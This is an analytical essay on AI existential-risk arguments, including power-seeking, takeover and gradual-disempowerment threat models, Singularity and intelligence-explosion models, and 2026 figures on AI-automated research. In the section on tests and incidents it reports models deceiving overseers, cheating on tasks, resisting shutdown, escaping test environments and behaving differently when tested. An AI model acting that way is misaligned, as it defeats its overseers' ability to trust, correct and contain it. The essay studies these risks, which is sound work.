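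Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but shows that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power, because they can give it different abilities, neither of which is simply greater than the other. For example, an agent that is happy with almost any outcome wants to be able to rule out the few bad ones, while an agent that cares about a single outcome wants to be able to make that one more likely.

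The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents with goals, unless gaining it required too great a sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. The theory is therefore most predictive for an AI that has a realistic chance of dominating the world, and much less so for one with many strong rivals. Even then, gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others, and conflict starts when they want different toppings and stop deferring.

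### Carlsmith's calculation

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step of his argument would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
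| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent, and the third and fifth steps reduce it most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is terrible but far from the end of human control.

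These figures are out of date. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first step also looks much less uncertain than it did in 2021, because AI agents can now carry out long plans and break into well-protected computer networks. If we set its probability to 1 and keep the others the same, the product is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 8 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the other numbers would probably change too. If such AI arrives decades before 2070, researchers will have less time to learn how to align it, and there will be more years in which something could go wrong by then.

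Multiplying guesses in this way has well-known problems, and Carlsmith discusses several himself. Yudkowsky calls one of them the "multiple stage fallacy". People seldom give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into more steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent each come to about 11 per cent. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The fifth step assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and that nobody managed to prevent it, so the situation by then may be worse than it looks today. A catastrophe could also skip a step, which makes the product too low even if every number in it is right.

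Using fewer steps has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also got about 5 per cent with a three-step version, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions, so this is not an independent check. With low and high guesses for each step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may have influenced him.

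The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for measuring the risk. A sceptic who puts the third step at 4 per cent but accepts Carlsmith's other estimates gets a total of about half a per cent, so the two disagree about how hard alignment is. Someone can also take every step seriously and still think that humanity will probably keep control. The certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is justified only if nearly every step is close to certain, which is far more than the argument itself requires.

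### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They find the second plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If so, no single sense of "intelligence" supports both premises, because a machine that could outwit humanity could also reconsider its goal of making paperclips.

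In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This seems right. If a machine is better than people at achieving its goals, it can defeat people whether or not it ever thinks about those goals. Thinking about them might not improve them anyway. Plenty of intelligent people have thought hard about terrible goals and kept them, and a machine would have to judge its goals by some standard, when its existing goals might be the only standard it has.

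The remaining part of the objection is about how minds develop. Perhaps nothing can become skilled at every kind of task without also becoming able and inclined to revise its goals. Nobody has shown this, and even if it were true, the revised goals might not be good for us. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could cause "very significant damage" if people designed or used it badly.

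### From useful power to catastrophe

*Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a 2024 review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, discusses two influential arguments. One is that AI systems may seek power. The other is that human-level AI would quickly lead to far more capable AI, which would make any power-seeking more dangerous. The review defines instrumental convergence as the claim that subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are useful for many final goals. Thorstad thinks definitions like this leave out the hard part, which is showing that an AI would pursue those subgoals even by harmful means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

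His objection separates three claims: that power is useful to many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The extinction story depends on the third claim, but most of the arguments support only the first. To get from the first to the third, we need a reason to think that AI would care very little about what happened to people.

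Thorstad doubts that misguided rewards would produce such an AI. He takes up Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials. When he put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is a good reason to drop the version of the extinction story in which a machine destroys the world because it takes an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence against the general argument, which is about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. A model's answer to a direct question shows that it knows what people consider wrong, but it could know this and still do wrong during such a task.

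Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorem is stronger. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with what he calls Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which an agent can do nothing but count sheep. An agent can never leave Dreamland, but it has more options there than anywhere else. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents should choose to enter, so engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem will say that a clever agent would see that those states are much the same. But then the number of options no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the theorem no longer gives good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

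Together these objections show that nobody has proved that AI would seek power catastrophically, but they leave open the possibility that it would, and Thorstad does not claim otherwise. How much this matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

### Whether people would stay in control

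Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more practical objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They write that species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. None of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply it with electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep humanity alive. It could do without us only if machines ran every mine, power station and chip factory. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, with many chances for people to step in.

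This is a good reason not to expect an attack now. It is less reassuring about the future, because an AI that could plan might wait until it no longer needed people, and companies are automating their factories for their own reasons. An AI could also depend on people without leaving them in charge or treating them well, as farmers do with cattle.

Richards and colleagues also compare the fear of extinction with Pascal's wager, since an infinitely bad outcome would outweigh everything else however unlikely it was. Price accepts that acting on every tiny chance of disaster would be absurd, but he replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the comparison does not apply. His reply depends on how good those estimates are, and they are guesses much like Carlsmith's.

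Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the broadest case for human control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because reorganising hospitals, banks and factories around a new method takes longer than inventing it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power, since people decide what it can access. They argue that a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They recommend audits, monitoring, strict limits on access, and measures to help society cope when something goes wrong.

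This works well against clumsy machines, but less well against one that behaves impeccably until it is given more authority, which is the case that worries Carlsmith. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to be solved with better detection. Their argument also relies on organisations being patient, whereas Carlsmith expected the least responsible ones to use risky systems first and the rest to follow for fear of being left behind.

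More technical knowledge may not settle this. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly about how technology develops over long periods. Two engineers could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the world will have ten years to adapt or fifty.

### What tests and incidents show

In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found the theoretical case for power-seeking fairly strong but the observed evidence weak. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers added to that evidence, reporting models that deceived their overseers, cheated on tasks or tried to avoid shutdown, mostly in tests designed to elicit such behavior. Companies also reported agents that broke out of the test environments meant to contain them.

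These cases show that an AI can take harmful, unrequested steps to finish a task it was given. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, so the idea is no longer purely theoretical. But the cases don't show that any model has a lasting goal of its own that conflicts with ours. A model told to pursue a goal at all costs may resist shutdown just because it is following that instruction. A model may also be imitating the many stories about rebellious machines in its training data. The evidence for a misaligned goal would be stronger if the same unwanted aim appeared under many different instructions, even when it interfered with the task.

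The damage may be the same in either case. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could harm patients just as much if it was only trying to be helpful.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret too, because some models can detect when they are being tested. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising power-seeking whenever testers see it could backfire, because power-seeking often leads to useful results and training might reward models that do it discreetly. Passing a test is therefore some evidence that a model is safe, but weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge or a drug.

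### Catastrophe without an uprising

AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever tried to seize power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the familiar kind of risk "decisive", because one sudden event caused by a superintelligence ends humanity or ruins its future. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

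Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed public trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments spy on everyone, and criminals can hack people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot work together because nobody believes anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Several kinds of AI have contributed to the disaster, but none planned it.

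One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, because supply chains and economies largely recovered. Her scenario makes a global disaster believable, but she doesn't give enough support for the claim that nobody could ever rebuild.

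The distinction still matters for policy. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh suggests international controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. Accumulative risk requires many regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for signs of a banking crisis. If she is right, work on fraud, surveillance and unemployment is also work on existential risk.

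Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a quieter outcome, in which society keeps running but people lose their influence over it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government that relies on workers for taxes and soldiers for defence has a reason to keep both reasonably content, but that reason weakens if AI does the work and the fighting. Each replacement may make sense on its own, since a company that keeps slower human managers could lose its customers to one that doesn't. The process requires no hostile AI and no single leap in capability. People might live comfortably for years before finding that they could no longer change anything important.

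Owning the machines, having the vote, and getting timely warnings from well-aligned AI would give people real but limited protection. Shareholders' rights depend on courts that enforce them, and a warning is of little use to a company or country that would fall behind if it acted alone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think prevention would take international coordination and extensive regulation.

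*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both gradual accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose control. The assumption is a problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because blackouts, crashes and wars would also hit the chip factories and data centres that AI depends on. It is less of a problem for gradual disempowerment, because the economy can keep growing while people lose their say in it.

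## The Singularity: three claims under one word

How fast AI improves partly determines how long people would have to notice that they were losing their say. In the Singularity story, it improves too fast for anyone to keep up. But people now use the word for much more than speed. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", collects views on whether AI can be morally good, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will ever be conscious. Someone could answer yes to all three and still expect AI to improve slowly.

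Yudkowsky was already complaining in 2007 that people used "Singularity" for different claims. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year separates three schools of thought, which he calls accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest and a bold version, and he argues that the modest versions support one another while the bold ones tend to contradict each other.

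### Acceleration, horizon and explosion

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, makes the case for accelerating change. People use today's tools to build better ones, so technology improves faster and faster. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A plain doubling every decade gives about 15,000. His figure is presumably higher because he expected the doubling itself to speed up.)

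Kurzweil's evidence is strongest for computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by the end of the century. His evidence for progress in general is much weaker, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it, and a list of great inventions depends on who draws it up. Kurzweil's Singularity is the nearly vertical part of the curve. He accepts that growth would remain finite, with no mathematical break, and would only look like a break to people whose minds had not improved.

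The event horizon claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and is named after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that once minds greater than ours drive progress, "our models must be discarded". Vinge listed four ways to create such minds: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

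Yudkowsky explains the bold version with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a beginner who could not foresee a single move could still predict that it would win. In the same way, if we knew a superintelligence's goals, we might know roughly what it would achieve without knowing how. Kurzweil rejects the horizon because he thinks people are good enough at abstract thought to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

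The third idea is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, and although no one did, his argument does not depend on the date.

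Any of these claims could be true without the other two. Engineers could keep making computers cheaper at an exponential rate without any machine ever designing a better one. A drug that made a few people far cleverer than anyone alive today could make the future unpredictable, even if they never found a way to become cleverer still. An intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress if one discovery made machines good enough to improve themselves. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they would bring a sharp break in history.

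The bold versions make conflicting predictions about the same period. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the future after superintelligence is predictable, which Vinge denies. They also assume that progress will follow the same trend after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion.

None of the three claims implies that people will merge with machines. Kurzweil expects this merger, and Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence might begin with linking people to computers. But an intelligence explosion could happen entirely in data centres, without changing human bodies.

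### An equation for the feedback loop

Good's argument shows that better machines could lead to better machines, but not how fast. That depends on how much each gain in capability helps with the next one. A common model is

dI/dt = k·I^p

where I is the AI's capability, dI/dt is the speed at which it grows, k sets the general pace, and p measures how far capability speeds its own growth. If p is 0, a more capable AI improves no faster than a less capable one. If p is 1, doubling its capability doubles the speed of improvement, and if p is 2, doubling its capability makes improvement four times as fast.

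Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. Capability then starts out growing at 10 per cent a year in all three cases below.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The middle column of results shows ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. In the last column, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

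Capability eventually becomes infinite for any value of p above 1, but this may take a long time, such as a century when p is 1.1. In that case, capability reaches 2.87 after ten years, only slightly above the 2.72 of exponential growth, so ten years of data might not be enough to tell the two apart.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes capability would become infinite. Physicists usually take an infinity in a model as a sign that the model has left something out and stops working before that point. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of population growth, and it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation had described the past well, but then birth rates fell, and about eight billion people were alive when the date passed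 last month.

Ord points out that the equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and they reach infinite speed after four years. But suppose no round can take less than three months, because someone has to make the new chips. The computers are then 32 times as fast after four years, and from then on their speed grows 16-fold every year, which is astonishing but never becomes infinite.

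Ord proves a general version of this. Growth can reach infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. In that case, even small and dwindling gains are enough, as long as their total grows without limit. Otherwise, no gain per round is large enough. He thinks it is very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, since training a model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

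Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, for example when capability (I) grows at a rate proportional to I × log I. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form because "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. So Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the word "Singularity", doubted that there would be one in the mathematical sense.

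In the scenario Ord finds plausible, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human researchers. Progress then accelerates as machines take over more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off. People living through the second phase might well call it a singularity. It could end far short of perfect intelligence, because chips, training data or the AI's basic design might reach their limits first.

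### Chalmers's argument

An equation can't tell us what p is. The best-known philosophical argument that AI would keep improving itself comes from David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

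1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is less dramatic than it sounds. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban, stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create others.

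Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, which avoids the question of consciousness. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The premise looks much more plausible now that AI systems are proving theorems and doing a day's programming unaided.

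The second premise depends on how people create the AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Parents can make a human-level intelligence, but they can't make a genius by trying harder, and a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still only match an ordinary brain. Programs and training methods can nearly always be improved. Today's AI comes from training, so the premise fits it well.

The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself, which Chalmers says depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines can keep improving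 forever and never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same objection with different numbers: if each change is half the size of the last, a system may never get beyond doubling its intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. This is correct, but that sum grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. At one generation a month, AI would need about a thousand years to become ten times as capable. The reply therefore supports the Singularity story only if the generations also get much shorter.

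Chalmers has two better answers. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to get to AI++. It could also be about programming ability rather than intelligence in general, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. The explosion would then matter to the rest of us only if other abilities improved along with programming. Chalmers thinks this is more likely for science than for wisdom or happiness. Whether other abilities would improve is still an open question for today's AI because, as Ord points out, much of the recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. An AI that became vastly better at such tasks might not become much better at judging a novel or running a country.

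Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to go ahead. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might prevent such AI, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Unlike many critics of the Singularity story, David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines might one day think as well as people. He disputes what is supposed to happen next. He points out that Chalmers gives little support for the proportionality thesis. The main evidence is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest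 discoveries had not yet been made. It is also unclear whether Turing was only slightly better than everyone else at designing machines. This objection succeeds and leaves the thesis with little direct evidence.

Thorstad also gives five reasons to expect growth to slow. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He is right to apply this to the claim that rapid growth will continue until machines exceed us as we exceed mice. Bostrom, for example, describes a model in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. But AI that became ten times as productive and then stalled could still change the world enormously, even though it would fall far short of a singularity in Thorstad's sense. Much weaker evidence would justify taking that possibility seriously.

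His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy discoveries. However, chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. Supporters of the intelligence explosion expect AI to supply the extra researchers, but it would not automatically supply the extra money or factories.

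This is closely related to his third reason, bottlenecks. If engineers speed up the parts of a job that take nine-tenths of the time, and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a factory to make them costs billions of dollars. Limits like these would end an explosion eventually, but Chalmers thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the limits of what physics allows. If he is right, growth could go a long way before it stopped.

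Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in programs' ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look steady on one reasonable scale and explosive on another. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it is also a problem for his opponents, who need a scale to support their claim that intelligence will explode.

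### Can more researchers outrun harder problems?

Recent work has turned the argument about hard-to-find ideas into a question that people could in principle answer with data. It uses a model from the economist Charles Jones, which Ord explains. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that its efficiency is the research labour each chip provides. If efficiency doubles, the chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. But twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because some duplicate one another's work. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much the extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the equation above, p equals 1 + λ − β.

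So growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an explosion is possible even with diminishing returns. Thorstad acknowledges that many supporters already include diminishing returns in their models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the threshold in terms of the returns to research. A software-driven explosion occurs if and only if those returns stay above 1 as the technology improves. With returns of 1.2, each additional 1 per cent of accumulated research raises the growth rate by 0.2 per cent, while with returns of 0.8 it lowers the rate by 0.2 per cent.

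Ord warns that even a correct estimate of returns over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode, because the returns may change later. He also points out that efficiency is not intelligence. The model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, like hiring a million more scientists of the same quality. Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. A million tireless researchers would still matter a great deal, but they might not produce the minds beyond our understanding that Vinge described.

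Software is also only one possible feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two more, one in which AI improves chip design and another in which it automates the factories that make chips. All three loops together might sustain an explosion even if better software alone could not. That explosion would probably start later and more slowly, because building a factory takes much longer than training a model. It would also be easier for outsiders to see coming.

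### What AI companies measured in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that whether anyone could solve alignment in that case is "something we are least certain about".

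Anthropic's figures show that AI's role in the company's research and development is growing quickly. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. In an earlier test, the company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

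*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) examines research tasks that OpenAI staff gave to the company's agents, each of which would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 per cent of them unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can do, so the agents might do worse on a random selection.

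These figures measure AI's share of the work, while an intelligence explosion is about how fast the research produces results. As Thorstad's point about bottlenecks suggests, a large share of the work can bring a much smaller gain in speed. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Anthropic's research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. That estimate is too low if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, and too high if people spend much of their time checking Claude's work. Still, it shows why a company can automate a lot of its research without an explosion. Infobae (October 2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported that each of the company's engineers was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research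 is going 45 times as fast.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This is the most direct of the measurements, and it counts against the view that an explosion was already under way there.

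Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to contradict it. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed by then, or he may have been using the term loosely. But both statements could also be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might have to do a growing share of the research just to keep progress steady, much as chip companies had to keep hiring. An interview remark is also weaker evidence of acceleration than an index would be.

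There is some sign of acceleration elsewhere. The Next Web reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own, as measured by the non-profit METR, has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. Because the doubling time has shrunk, this growth is faster than exponential. Ord advises caution about this measure because it would go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in METR's tests. Such an AI might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from experience.

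The figures from 2026 fit an early stage of the acceleration that Ord describes, in which machines take over more of the work and people still limit the pace. They also fit a future in which the remaining human work is hard to automate and progress stays on its old trend. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

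### In the Singularity, or on the eve of it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the word in several senses within two years. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story online: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that it could mean either that we might live in a simulation or that we can't know when the critical moment in an AI takeoff happens. On the second reading, he was referring to an intelligence explosion but not claiming that one had begun.

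Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." This borrows Vinge's image but not his claim that the future beyond it is unpredictable, because Altman then predicts what AI will be able to do in 2026 and 2027. He also describes AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. But the essay's main idea is that enormous change will feel gradual to the people living through it, as each wonder soon becomes routine. This is closest to Kurzweil's accelerating change.

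By July 2026 Altman was more definite. *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era* (Mullick, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mullick takes this to mean that AI is helping to build better AI, which would make it a claim about an intelligence explosion. In the quoted remarks, Altman himself says only that a time he had long awaited had arrived and that he expected it to be wonderful for the world. If he did mean an explosion, the measurements support him only weakly, because they show that a feedback loop exists but not that it is causing runaway progress.

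In December, five months after saying that the singularity was here, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports enough of the conversation to show that he was making two claims. He made Vinge's claim when he said that it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly, though he also named some things he expected, including nanobots, a space elevator and an end to the common cold. His other claim was about an intelligence explosion that has not yet happened. He was not very confident that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for people.

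Altman concluded that governments would need to limit how far AI gets ahead of human understanding, at least until people become smarter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Vinge thought such limits were hopeless, because any country that forbade the research would ensure that someone else did it first. Altman's proposal assumes that people can still postpone the Singularity.

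## Merging with machines: the technology and the question of survival

In the Singularity story, people keep up with ever more capable machines by merging with them. "Merging" can mean connecting a living brain to a computer with an implant, or uploading a mind by copying the brain's functional organisation to a computer that then runs it. Implants already exist, but uploading is hypothetical, and success with implants is only weak evidence that uploading would work.

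### What proponents predict

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. He predicts that microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that people will be a million times more intelligent by 2045. The 2029 date no longer looks eccentric, but it is a forecast about software. Even if it comes true, the other predictions won't become much more likely, because devices inside the body have to go through animal experiments and years of medical trials.

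Some of this work is still at an early stage. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense. The company wants people to inhale nanoparticles, which a magnetic cap would control inside the brain. Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Subsense was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it displayed was a mock-up.

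In 2016, Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink and warned that people might become something like house cats to a superior AI. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, by typing or talking. Musk thinks a fast enough connection to the brain would let them keep up with AI.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman is more concerned with conflict. He thinks that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His idea of merging is broad enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot. Dazed's *Braaains* quotes another line from the essay, where he says the merge "has already started" and gives our phones as an example.

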